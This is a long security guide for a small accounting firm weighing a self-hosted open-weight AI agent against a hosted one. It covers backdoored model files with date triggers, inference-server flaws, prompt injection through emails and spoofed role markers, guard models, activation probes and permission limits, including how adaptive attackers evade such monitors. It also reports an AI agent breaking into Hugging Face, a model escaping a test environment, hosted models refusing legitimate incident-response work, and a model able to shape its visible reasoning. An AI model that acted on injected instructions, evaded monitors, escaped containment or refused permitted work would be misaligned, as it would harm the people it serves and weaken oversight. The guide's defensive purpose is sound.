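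In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compared Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. They argue that a model may be even harder to trace because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairs' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions.

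Much of the chairs' case is about other problems, including commercial dependence and the hacking abilities of Chinese models. They also draw on a joint advisory in which the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese developers of copying American models. These may be good reasons for a national policy, but they aren't evidence that a downloaded model will attack the firm that runs it.

Defenders of local models reply that an operator can freeze the weights, inspect them and run the model without internet access. A hosted provider can change its model at any time, and Gold himself notes that an API could treat requests differently depending on the customer's country or organization. Customers can't check for this. Microsoft's scanner, for example, doesn't work on models available only through an API.

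Freezing and inspecting model files provides less protection than it seems to. The SilentCall trigger was a date, so a frozen file could pass every test in December and start stealing in January. Inspection also depends on how well the detection methods work.

Isolation is a much stronger protection. As Matsuoka points out, a model on a machine without a network connection can't "phone home", whatever its weights contain. This works for the accounting firm, whose agent doesn't need an outbound connection, but it does little to answer Gold, because a coding agent often needs both a command line and the internet. Isolation also doesn't prevent a model from putting wrong figures in a tax return.

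Gold is right that using a model in a coding agent requires about as much trust as installing software, but that doesn't rule out all open-weight models. He trusts OpenAI, so an official copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b should meet his standard.

A model's national origin is some evidence of risk, although Matsuoka treats it as none. Anyone who repackages a model can add a backdoor, but the original developer has the most opportunity, and it matters which government can pressure that developer. Origin matters little for an isolated agent that drafts letters, but for an agent with a command line and passwords, it is a good reason to prefer a developer that the firm could take to court. A federal contractor has another reason to avoid Chinese models, since it might have to replace them if Congress adopts the recommendations.

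### Steps before first use

1. **Use the official source.** The firm should download from the developer's own repository and check the account name carefully. If the developer offers no compressed copy, someone with technical skills can make one from the official weights, which avoids relying on a volunteer's file.

2. **Pin the version and record the hash.** A repository's contents can change, so the firm should note the exact version it downloads. It should also compute a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the one the developer publishes. A match means that the firm has the developer's file, not that the file is harmless.

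3. **Choose a safe format.** Safetensors and GGUF are both reasonable, and the firm should refuse pickle files. It should also update the inference server before loading anything.

4. **Review the template and any code.** The template should match the official one. Inference servers usually run a repository's own code only if the operator allows it, and the firm should leave that setting off. If a model won't work without the code, the firm should have a programmer read it or pick another model.

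5. **Run it first without a network.** The first machine should have no client files or passwords on it. The firm can give the agent made-up tasks that use its everyday phrases, first with today's date and then with dates in the next few years. Someone should read the log of tool calls, since a backdoored agent may not mention them in its replies, and look into any attempt to connect to the internet. This could miss a trigger that nobody thought to try, so a clean result is not a reason to give the agent more access.

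## Secure and update the inference server

The inference server that runs the model handles every client email and tool result as plain text, so an intruder who can read the server's memory can read them without hijacking the agent. The provider of a hosted model patches the server and can also improve the model, but a firm that runs a local model has to do both itself.

### The Ollama memory leak

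Ollama is one of the most popular programs for running open-weight models. Early in 2026 it had a flaw, CVE-2026-7482, that let anyone who could send it requests read its memory. An attacker could supply a model file with a stated data size larger than its actual size, and Ollama would read past the end of the data into adjacent memory.

The CVE Program's official record, *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), lists API keys, standing instructions and other users' conversations among the data at risk. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, reports in its advisory *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that when an agent runs on Ollama, its tool results pass through the same memory. At the accounting firm, those results would include the tax returns it chose a local model to protect.

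Ollama fixed the flaw about three weeks after Cyera reported it, but most users had no way of knowing that for another two months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2 | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| February 24 or 25 | Ollama releases the fix in version 0.17.1 |
| March 2 | Cyera asks MITRE, which runs the CVE catalog, for a number |
| April 28 | Echo, another organization that can issue CVE numbers, assigns one |
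| May 1 or 4 | The CVE record becomes public |
| May 2 | Cyera publishes its technical report |

The fix was available for more than nine weeks before the CVE record was published, whichever of the slightly different reported dates are right. *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) gives February 24 for the release, but in Cyera's timeline Ollama first shared a proposed fix on February 25. Time zones may explain the difference. Cyera gives May 1 for the CVE record, but the record itself is dated May 4. Cyera also lists a follow-up on February 29, a day that didn't exist in 2026.

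The release notes for version 0.17.1, reproduced on GitHub (2026), list support for a new model design, better memory use and web search, but no security fix. On February 26, after the release, Cyera warned Ollama that users would see no reason to update quickly unless it labeled the fix as a security patch. Many security scanners rely on CVE numbers, so, as Hartmann points out, they could not flag the flaw for about two months.

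An attacker had to be able to reach the server. Cyera says Ollama accepts connections from any network by default, but the CVE Program and Hartmann say it accepts them only from the same machine unless someone changes a setting. A firm that had left the setting alone was probably safe from outsiders. When the record came out, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

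Restricting connections didn't protect against two other flaws, which affected Ollama's automatic updater on Windows. The updater ran whatever it downloaded without checking who had signed it, so an attacker who controlled the connection, for instance on hotel Wi-Fi, could substitute a malicious program. The security company Striga reported the flaws on January 27, according to The Hacker News, and published them after 90 days without a fix. Ollama's developers added a fix to the source code on May 11, but Hartmann found that it had not reached a released version by the next day. The safest choice in this case was to turn off automatic updates, although leaving them on is usually good advice.

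### Flaws in vLLM and llama.cpp

vLLM, an inference server that suits larger installations, had a flaw that an attacker could exploit with a video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1 as affected, but only on servers running a model that accepts video. If a request contained a video's web address, the server fetched and decoded the file, as Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* explains, and a malicious file could then run commands on the server. Requiring an API key didn't prevent this, because one route processed the video before checking the key.

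Neither GitLab nor Red Hat discusses whether an email to an agent could trigger the flaw, but it seems possible. If someone emailed the accounting firm a link to a video and the harness passed the link to the model, the server would fetch the file. The attack would be harder this way, because the full version also relied on an error message that revealed a memory address, and someone who only sends email wouldn't normally see that message.

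llama.cpp is the engine inside many other programs, including LM Studio. Ollama has also used it for models in the GGUF format since version 0.30, according to Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026). A flaw in llama.cpp can therefore affect people who have never heard of it.

In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) describe ten flaws they found in llama.cpp for Cyera. They could not complete the disclosure process with the project's maintainers. Five of the flaws were still in the build they checked on June 1, so they published their own patches.

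One of the five, CVE-2026-43631, affects llama.cpp's server if the operator has set it to unload the model after an idle period. A request that arrives during unloading can make the server use memory it has already released, which may let an attacker run code. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* says that the attacker has to time the request precisely and that turning off idle unloading removes the risk.

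The title of the CVE Program's record, *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), gives b9060 as the last affected build. But Tokarev and Itach still found the flaw in build b9445, so an operator who relied on the title could have wrongly concluded that the newer build was safe.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Could an email to the agent trigger it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
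| Ollama memory leak | Access to the server | No, unless a hijacked agent can send commands to its own server | Version 0.17.1 |
| Ollama updater on Windows | Control of the connection to the update site | No | Turn off automatic downloads until a fixed version is installed |
| vLLM video flaw | A way to get a video address to the server | Possibly, if the harness passes on videos from outsiders | Version 0.14.1 |
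| llama.cpp idle flaw | Access to the server at the right moment | Unlikely, because of the timing | Turn off idle unloading |

vLLM's security guide warns operators not to rely on an API key alone, because the key protects only some of the paths on which the server accepts requests. An older version of the guide describes an unprotected path that gave the same access to the model as the protected ones. NVD's *CVE-2026-48746* describes a flaw, fixed in vLLM 0.22.0, that let attackers bypass the key. The firm should block unwanted connections with a firewall and treat the key as an extra precaution.

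### 175,000 exposed servers

Many operators don't block connections at all. The security company SentinelLABS worked with Censys, which scans the internet, to find Ollama servers that anyone online could reach. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 of these servers in 130 countries over 293 days, and that just over 48% advertised support for tool calling.

Ollama servers usually become exposed because of one setting, the address they listen on. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. Operators often change this so that coworkers can share one powerful computer, and Ollama then accepts connections from every network the computer is on. If one of those networks is the internet and no firewall blocks the connection, strangers can use the model for free, since Ollama doesn't require a password. They can also exploit any flaw that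 requires access to the server.

The number exposed at any one time was well below 175,000. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the servers only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. Some machines may have been counted more than once because home internet addresses change. Cyera put the number of exposed servers at about 300,000 in May 2026 but didn't say how many still ran a vulnerable version.

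A server can support tool calls without having any tools connected to it, because the harness runs the calls. SentinelLABS treats the tool-calling figure as a sign that these systems can execute functions and reach other software, but the scan couldn't show whether a harness was attached or what it was allowed to do.

These counts also don't measure what share of self-hosted servers are badly run, because a scan finds only exposed servers and nobody knows how many others sit behind firewalls. The accounting firm could avoid exposing its own server with one correct setting and a firewall, but an accountant could undo that by changing the setting to share a model with a colleague.

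### Patching the model

A model's weakness to injection is harder to patch than a software flaw. A provider that learns of a new attack can add a filter or retrain its model, and every customer gets the change at once. The developer of an open-weight model may release a better version, but each operator has to find out about it, download it, check the files, test the agent again and switch.

Many operators seem slow to switch to newer models. SentinelLABS found that the most common model families on exposed Ollama servers were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order, by every measure it used. Qwen2 and Gemma2 both have successors. Careless operators are probably overrepresented in this sample, so it is only weak evidence about everyone else.

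There is little public evidence on how quickly developers respond to reports of injection weaknesses. A model's tendency to follow planted instructions usually doesn't get a CVE number and a dated record, as software flaws do. The best-documented cases involve the software around a hosted model. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Anthropic was slower to close the file-upload route that Johann Rehberger made public in October 2025, and the route still worked about three months later.

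The two Qwen models that Chen and colleagues retrained with SecPO are probably the closest thing to a patch for open-weight models. An operator already running the original Qwen has to find and install the new version.

Hosted providers can deliver a fix faster, but these few cases don't show that they usually do. Before choosing a provider, the firm could ask whether the provider accepts reports of prompt injection and how long its last fix took. With a local model, the firm can respond to a new attack by changing the standing instructions or removing a tool, which takes minutes and doesn't depend on the model's developer.

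### When a hosted model changes or disappears

A provider's control over its model can also cause problems for customers, as when OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week. The provider may lose that control too. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1.

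A firm whose agent depended on one of those models would have needed a substitute for 19 days. Downloaded weights would have kept working. A firm that prefers a hosted model can get much of the same protection by testing its agent in advance on a second model, preferably from another provider. A small local model might be good enough for the most urgent work.

An update to the inference server can change an agent's behavior even if the model's weights stay the same. For example, Ollama 0.12.7 began accepting some tool calls that didn't follow the expected format, according to the release notes on GitHub. That makes an agent more useful, but it could also remove the accidental protection a weak model gets when its faulty tool calls fail.

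### Text that imitates a role marker

Chat models use special tokens to mark where each party's turn begins and ends. These tokens have their own numbers in the tokenizer, but anyone can type the characters that represent them. The server should treat those characters as ordinary text when they appear in an email or on a web page.

Self-hosted servers such as vLLM and LM Studio sometimes convert text that imitates role markers into real markers, according to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a page in the agent's documentation. An email to an accounting firm could then seem to the model to end partway through, with the rest appearing to come from the firm itself. This could also weaken the protection that models get from Meta SecAlign or SecPO training, which relies on role markers.

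OpenClaw removes the markers used by several model families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss, before outside text reaches the model. According to OpenClaw, OpenAI and Anthropic already clean up requests on their own servers. This third-party claim is plausible because a provider has to handle only its own models' markers. An operator who runs a new or unusual open-weight model should check that its markers are on the harness's list.

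The firm can check for this weakness by putting the model's marker text into a harmless document, sending it through the harness and looking at the token numbers that reach the model. The text should be missing or appear as several ordinary tokens. If it appears as a single special token, the firm should fix the server's settings or have the harness remove the text. An attacker can still write a persuasive request in plain English after this fix.

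### Instructions that no longer fit

Every server limits how much context it will process, and that limit may be far lower than the model's own. In early 2026, Ollama 0.15.5 began setting its default limit according to the computer's graphics memory. The default was 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, for computers with less than 24 gigabytes. It was 32,768 tokens for those with 24 to 48 gigabytes and 262,144 above that.

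The accounting agent could exceed 4,096 tokens on its first client. Suppose the standing instructions take 800 tokens, the tool descriptions 1,200, the accountant's request 100, the client's email 400 and the client's file 2,500. The total is 5,000 before the agent fetches any tax guidance.

The server then has to reject the request or leave something out. If it drops the oldest text without returning an error, it loses the standing instructions first, including any rule against obeying requests in emails. A server might instead keep those instructions and drop older messages, but then the accountant's request could disappear while the client's email remains. An attacker could try to cause either loss by sending a very long email.

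The firm should set the context limit itself, high enough for its longest routine task, and confirm that the computer has enough memory for it. The harness should count tokens before each request and stop with an error if the context exceeds the limit. To test whether the server drops instructions, the firm can add a harmless rule at the start of the standing instructions, such as ending every draft with a reference code, and then give the agent increasingly long documents. If the code disappears, the server may have dropped the rule or the model may have overlooked it, so the firm should compare the number of tokens the harness sent with the number the server processed.

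### A baseline configuration

These settings would suit a firm with one server and one agent:

- **Incoming connections.** The server accepts connections only from the harness. If both run on one machine, the server can listen on the local address. If they don't, a firewall should block every other machine. Someone should confirm from another computer that the port is closed, because software can ignore its own settings. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* describes a vLLM component that listened on every network regardless of the address the operator had chosen.

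- **Permitted requests.** A small program in front of the server, called a reverse proxy, asks for a password and passes on only requests to run the model. It blocks requests to add, copy or upload models, which the agent never needs.

- **Outgoing connections.** The server has none. This would have limited even the Ollama memory leak, because the attacker needed the server to send the stolen data out. Staff download updates on another computer and copy them over.

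- **Passwords and files.** The server runs under its own account, without administrator rights or access to client files. The firm keeps passwords and API keys out of the server's environment variables, which the Ollama flaw could expose.

- **Unused features.** The firm turns off video input, idle unloading and automatic update downloads. It also turns off Ollama's cloud models, which run on outside servers and appear in the same program as local ones. An accountant who picked one by mistake would send client data out of the firm. Ollama 0.16.2 added a setting that disables them.

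When a model runs across several machines, the cluster also needs its own private network. The machines exchange data over internal connections that, according to vLLM, operators should never expose to the internet or an untrusted network.

### Updates and staff time

The firm should install updates on a schedule rather than wait for security notices. If it had installed the latest Ollama release every month, it would have had the memory-leak fix by late March, about five weeks before Cyera published the details. Installing every release would be too much work for a small firm. Ollama went from version 0.17.1 in February to 0.40.17 by November 21, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026).

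The firm should install each update on a test copy first. A staff member runs a few ordinary tasks, the firm's injection tests, and the checks for role markers and context length. The firm should keep the old version for a week or two in case something breaks. Reading the release notes also helps the firm spot new features it might not want. Version 0.17.1, for example, fixed the memory leak but also let more models search the web from Ollama's app.

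The firm should fix some flaws before the monthly update. If strangers can reach the server and a published flaw lets them read its memory or run code, the firm should patch the server that day or turn it off. If the server accepts connections only from the harness, the firm can usually take a few days to patch it, unless content from outsiders could trigger the flaw.

The times below are rough estimates for one competent administrator looking after one server.

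| Task | Frequency | Time each | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read release notes and security advisories | Weekly | 15 minutes | 13 |
| Test and install a server update | Monthly | 3 hours | 36 |
| Install an urgent patch | About three times a year | 3 hours | 9 |
| Replace the model and retest the agent | Twice a year | 2 days | 32 |

The total is 90 hours, or about 11 working days a year, plus perhaps two days for the initial setup. A hosted model would save most of the 58 hours in the first three rows, although the firm would still have to update the harness. The firm would also still have to retest, because hosted models change too, at times the provider chooses.

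Eleven days a year is manageable for a firm of 40, but an urgent patch could arrive in the busiest week of tax season. The firm has no security staff, so it would probably need a contract with an outside IT company that promises same-day patching, and it should sign that contract before the server handles any client files.

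## Replace the provider's monitoring

A hosted provider patches its servers and also monitors the traffic through its API. A firm that runs a local model gives up that monitoring, but it may lose less than it expects, because only some of the monitoring protects the customer. Providers look for customers who misuse the model, for example to write malware, and this protects other people from customers such as the accounting firm. Some providers also protect the firm itself by screening the content its agent reads for injections, and some try to detect when a stranger is using its account or key.

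### Misuse detection

Anthropic uses classifiers to detect dangerous requests to its Fable models about subjects such as hacking and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model can answer it instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, accepting more false alarms to be more confident that the classifiers would catch real misuse.

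The switch to an older model can affect how easily someone hijacks the agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of today's Fable 5.2, reports a coding test in which the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Some of that difference may come from how the classifier sorts requests. It is most likely to divert requests that look like hacking, so Opus 4.8 probably received the more dangerous attacks. On a separate set of 1,804 fixed attacks, the success rate was about the same whichever model answered (0.06% and 0.07%). Tax work should rarely trigger these classifiers, but an operator who tests an agent on one model should know that a different model may sometimes answer.

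### Screening for injections

Anthropic also screens for attacks on its customers. Its prompt injection probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. Auto mode, now the default in its coding agent Claude Code, adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

The table shows the share of attempts that hijacked the agent, with the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded in parentheses. All the models reasoned before acting. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario, except in the browser test, where they had 10.

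| Test | Model | Without injection screening | With injection screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, newer attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.9% (38 of 40) | 12.8% (36 of 40) |
| Coding, newer attacker | Opus 5 | 90.9% (40 of 40) | 18.2% (40 of 40) |
| Coding, newer attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.5% (36 of 40) | 15.8% (35 of 40) |
| Coding, older attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31 of 40) | 2.1% (18 of 40) |
| Operating a graphical interface | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
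| Browser, with auto mode | Fable 5.1 | 2.6% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

Against the newer coding attacker, screening cut the success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 from more than one in two to about one in eight, but it saved only two of the 38 scenarios. An attacker who can keep trying will still usually get in. Screening does make them fail more often first, but this helps only if somebody notices the failures.

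The coding tests favored the attacker, which Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic treats the newer version as a stress test rather than as a forecast. The browser test was easier for the defense, because professional attackers wrote the attacks against an older model and did not revise them to get past auto mode. No attack succeeded in 110 scenarios, but the true share of breakable scenarios could still be as high as about 3%.

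The choice of model mattered about as much as the screening. Sonnet 5 without screening (19.5%) did almost as well as Opus 5 with it (18.2%), and screening helped Sonnet only slightly.

A provider can improve its screening without any work by its customers. In an earlier browser test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic's original safeguards lowered the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%. For the cheaper Haiku 4.5, the rate was 12.0% with no safeguards, 11.1% with the original ones and 2.4% with the improved ones.

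Using a better model may prevent more attacks than adding safeguards. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Within 200 attempts, attackers broke 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By September, attackers broke 14% of scenarios with Fable 5.1, with or without screening. If the two tests were similar, the change of model accounts for most of that improvement.

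Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate with these results, which is a serious omission because a filter that flagged every email would also stop every attack. Anthropic uses the screening in "many" of its products, and its desktop agent Claude Cowork always has it. The accounting firm would be calling the API from its own harness, so it should ask whether its requests get the same protection. CAISI left the hosted models' safeguards on in its comparison, but the results don't show whether a particular customer gets this screening.

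### Stolen keys and the conflict over retention

Someone who steals the firm's API key can run up its bill and may be able to read files stored under the account. Some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and it says stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. There seems to be no public figure for how many stolen keys any provider catches, or how quickly.

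A classifier can screen each tool result for injection as it arrives, without storing it. Key theft and organized misuse, however, often show up only as a pattern over days. The times, volumes and locations of requests might be enough to spot a stolen key, but finding an attack split across many innocent-looking requests requires their text, which the provider doesn't keep under zero retention.

Anthropic first resolved this conflict in favor of monitoring. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the 30-day rule for its most capable models took effect on June 9, 2026, even for organizations with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI introduced storage under the customer's control in August, according to The Stack, and Anthropic announced its own version in September. By November 23, Anthropic's enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers,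 according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

This improves privacy, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to find staff to review the alerts. The alerts are about misuse of the model, so they might reveal a stolen key but probably not a hijacked agent that forwards one tax return.

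A provider would have trouble recognizing that hijacking. It sees the prompts and the tool calls the model writes, but not the firm's mail server or client list. To the provider, an email that sends a client's return to a thief looks much like one that sends it to the client's mortgage broker. Even if the provider's classifier flags the request, the provider may not tell the firm. The Frontier Model Forum therefore lists monitoring for unusual behavior among the controls available to organizations that deploy agents, whichever model they use.

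A provider can see attacks across many customers, an advantage no single firm can reproduce. If an attacker sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes, a provider that serves many of the agents reading them may see the message repeatedly and update its filters, but a firm with a local model sees only the copy sent to it.

### When safeguards blocked a defender

In July 2026, misuse safeguards hindered Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that began when a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The agent then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site.

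To work out what had happened, staff analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the log, which was full of real attack commands, to hosted frontier models. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it referenced, on the company's systems during that analysis.

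Fortune (2026) later used a second Hugging Face report to identify the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part" of the work. The intruder was a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, then-unreleased model. According to Cisco Talos, a security research group, the unreleased model had escaped from a test environment.

This case shows that safeguards can fail a legitimate defender when time is critical, but not how often that happens. Hugging Face says the case isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The company was also unusually well placed to switch, since it works with open-weight models every day. It advises having a capable local model tested and ready before an incident.

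Cisco Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse legitimate work, then choose a remedy that fits their resources and tolerance for risk. One of its four options is a gateway that sends refused requests to a model the team controls. Talos also says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, though Hugging Face's own account doesn't mention a delay. The gateway is probably worth the trouble for a team that analyzes malware every day.

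Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.1 produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

The accounting firm doesn't need a second model for tax questions. After a break-in, it would call its outside IT company, so it should ask now whether that company has a local model that can read attack logs. The firm's logs would contain client records and possibly passwords, so keeping them off other companies' servers is as important as avoiding refusals.

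Hugging Face had alerts during the attack, but its system didn't give them enough priority or connect them until later, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The accounting firm will need a named person to receive alerts, including on weekends, or its monitoring will mostly help explain a theft afterwards.

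### What the firm can watch for itself

A local model loses the provider's view across customers but gives the operator a closer view of its own agent.

| What to watch | With a hosted model | With a local model |
|---|---|---|
| The same attack on many customers | The provider | Nobody |
| Prompts and answers | The provider and the operator | The operator |
| Raw reasoning | The provider; the operator usually gets a summary or nothing | The operator |
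| Internal activations | The provider | The operator, with a modified server |
| What each tool actually did | The operator | The operator |
| Outbound traffic from the operator's network | The operator | The operator |

The firm should start by keeping a complete log of each task. Every action passes through the harness, so the harness can record the accountant's request, each piece of outside content and its source, the model's reasoning, and every tool call and its result. The harness should write the log somewhere the agent can't reach, or a hijacked agent could alter it. The log will contain client files, so the firm also has to delete old entries on a schedule and restrict who can read the log.

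An agent's reasoning can show why it did something. If a client's file went to a strange address, the reasoning might show that the model had treated a line in an email as part of its task. A reviewer who sees only a hosted model's summary of its reasoning might miss that. But reasoning is not a reliable account of why a model acted. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than most earlier models, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Tool calls are better evidence, because the harness records what the agent did regardless of how the model explains it.

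A **guard model** is the closest local substitute for a provider's injection screening. The harness sends it each email or web page before the main model reads it. The guard model estimates how likely the text is to contain planted instructions, and the harness holds back anything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate mail. An accounting firm's mail is hard to screen because clients' emails contain many legitimate instructions, such as a request to send a form to a spouse.

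A guard can also check the agent's tool calls, judging the action rather than the wording of an email. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor worked this way and caught every SilentCall upload, but it was tested on only one command, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who varies the method.

Guards do worse against attackers who adapt, as with the 12.8% that got past Anthropic's screening in the coding test. Anthropic also cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defenses against prompt injection. If the guard is open-weight, an attacker can download it along with the main model and practice until a message gets past both. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone.

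**Activation probes.** An activation probe looks for an attack in the model's internal calculations. As a model reads an email, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a simple probe, someone collects emails with and without injections, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer. A small classifier then learns which patterns go with injections:

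p = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations for a new email, and *w* and *b* are the weights and constant that the classifier learned. The function σ turns the result into an estimated probability, *p*, that the email contains an injection. The model has already computed *h*, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Hosted providers don't expose activations to customers, so an operator needs a local model to build a probe that uses them. Even then, standard inference servers normally return text, so someone would have to modify the server to save the activations. The probe also has to be retrained for every new model, because activations differ between models.

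There is little public evidence on how well activation probes detect hijacking by adaptive attackers. Anthropic's screening results may be the closest evidence, but Anthropic says only that its "probes" inspect tool results, so they may not be activation probes. An attacker with the same weights can compute the same activations and look for wording that doesn't stand out in them. For a firm with no programmers, a probe is not worth building yet.

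**Outbound alerts** are simpler and probably more useful to the firm, because they don't require anyone to recognize an attack. If the local agent and its server have no reason to connect to the internet, the firewall can block every attempt and alert the IT company. This should produce almost no false alarms once the firm has turned off updates and usage reports. With a hosted model, the firewall can send an alert about any connection other than those to the provider's API.

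Alerts based on destination are less effective when an agent has to browse the web. The agent that broke into Hugging Face received its commands through public services, so some of its traffic went to addresses that many companies use. The firm could add a fake client to its files, with an invented name and email address that appear nowhere else. If those details turn up in a draft, a web request or another client's file, someone should investigate.

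### False alarms at the accounting firm

Suppose the agent handles 150 client emails a day and makes eight tool calls for each, or 1,200 calls in all. If a guard model checks every call and wrongly flags 1.73% of them, as Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor did, the firm can expect about 21 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take about an hour a day, or roughly 260 hours over 250 working days, almost three times the estimated time for maintaining the server.

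The interruptions would also affect many tasks. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a task with eight calls is 1 − (1 − 0.0173)⁸, or about 13%, so roughly one client email in eight would wait for a person to clear an alarm.

The firm can avoid most of this by checking fewer calls. Reading the tax authority's guidance does no harm by itself, but saving a draft reply could expose one client's figures to another.

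| | Guard checks every call | Guard checks only the final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Calls checked per day | 1,200 | 150 |
| False alarms per day | 21 | 2.6 |
| Review time per day | 62 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Review time per year | 260 hours | 32 hours |

Even with the shorter list, if one real hijacking occurred each month and the guard caught it, the reviewer would see about 55 false alarms for every real one, compared with more than 400 if the guard checked every call. People who see that many false alarms tend to stop reading them carefully. An accountant has to check the draft before sending it anyway, so the firm could show the warning beside it, with the suspicious passage highlighted.

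The 1.73% rate comes from software tasks, and a guard might do better or much worse on tax correspondence. Before relying on one, the firm should run it on a month of past tasks. Nearly all of those were presumably harmless, so the share it flags will be close to its false-alarm rate on the firm's work. A second run at the same threshold, with test injections planted in the tasks, will show how many of them the guard misses.

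## Limit what a hijacked agent can do

A guard model will miss some attacks, and no model resists all of them. Contestants in the Arena hijacked all 13 models that Dziemian and colleagues tested. The accounting firm should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes control its agent, whether the model is local or hosted, and use permissions to limit the damage.

Permissions help because ordinary software enforces them, whatever the model tries to do. In *Prompt Injection Evals*, Mikhalev (2026) gave six small open-weight models office tasks that included reports with planted instructions. Two models followed the planted instructions in half of their attempts. But none of the six managed to email an outside address, because the mail tool's server accepted only company addresses. One model ignored every planted instruction but still tried 18 times to send company data outside because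 its users had asked it to, and the server refused those emails too.

This was one engineer's small test, but a rule that rejects outside addresses should work as well on the thousandth attempt as on the first. The rule still allowed four of the models to send a total of 47 emails to colleagues nobody had named. At the accounting firm, an email like that could show a client's tax return to the wrong employee.

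### Permissions, from strongest to weakest

| Control | At the accounting firm | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | The agent can't send mail | Another tool can do the same job |
| Read-only access | The agent can read a client's file but not change it | The agent can still leak what it reads |
| Destination allowlist | The mail tool accepts only the client's address on file | An approved destination can pass data on |
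| Sandbox | The agent's code runs without passwords or a network | Someone opens a gap to add a feature |
| Human approval | An accountant sends each draft | People stop reading what they approve |

Removing a tool is the strongest limit because the agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, but another tool may provide the same ability. An agent without a mail tool can still send data if it has a command line and an internet connection. OpenClaw warns that approving an interpreter such as Python can have a similar effect, because the agent can then run code it writes itself. It offers a setting that requires separate approval for such code.

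An allowlist limits where an agent can send data but not what it sends. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an operator permits outgoing mail, an injection can still leak sensitive data in a plausible email. Agents also overshare in ways that checking their answers would miss. In *AgentLeak* (2026), five models passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62 to 86% of scenarios, while their answers to users contained almost none.

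Logs can also expose passwords. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes an agent whose tool calls were saved to a log file, along with any passwords they contained. When a user later asked the agent to read the log and troubleshoot a problem, it repeated the passwords in its reply. This is another reason to deny the agent access to the log.

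A sandbox limits the files, programs and network connections that the agent's code can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approach safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. An operator may also wrongly assume that the sandbox is on. OpenClaw's sandbox, for example, is optional, and without it commands normally run directly on the machine that hosts the agent.

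### Approval fatigue

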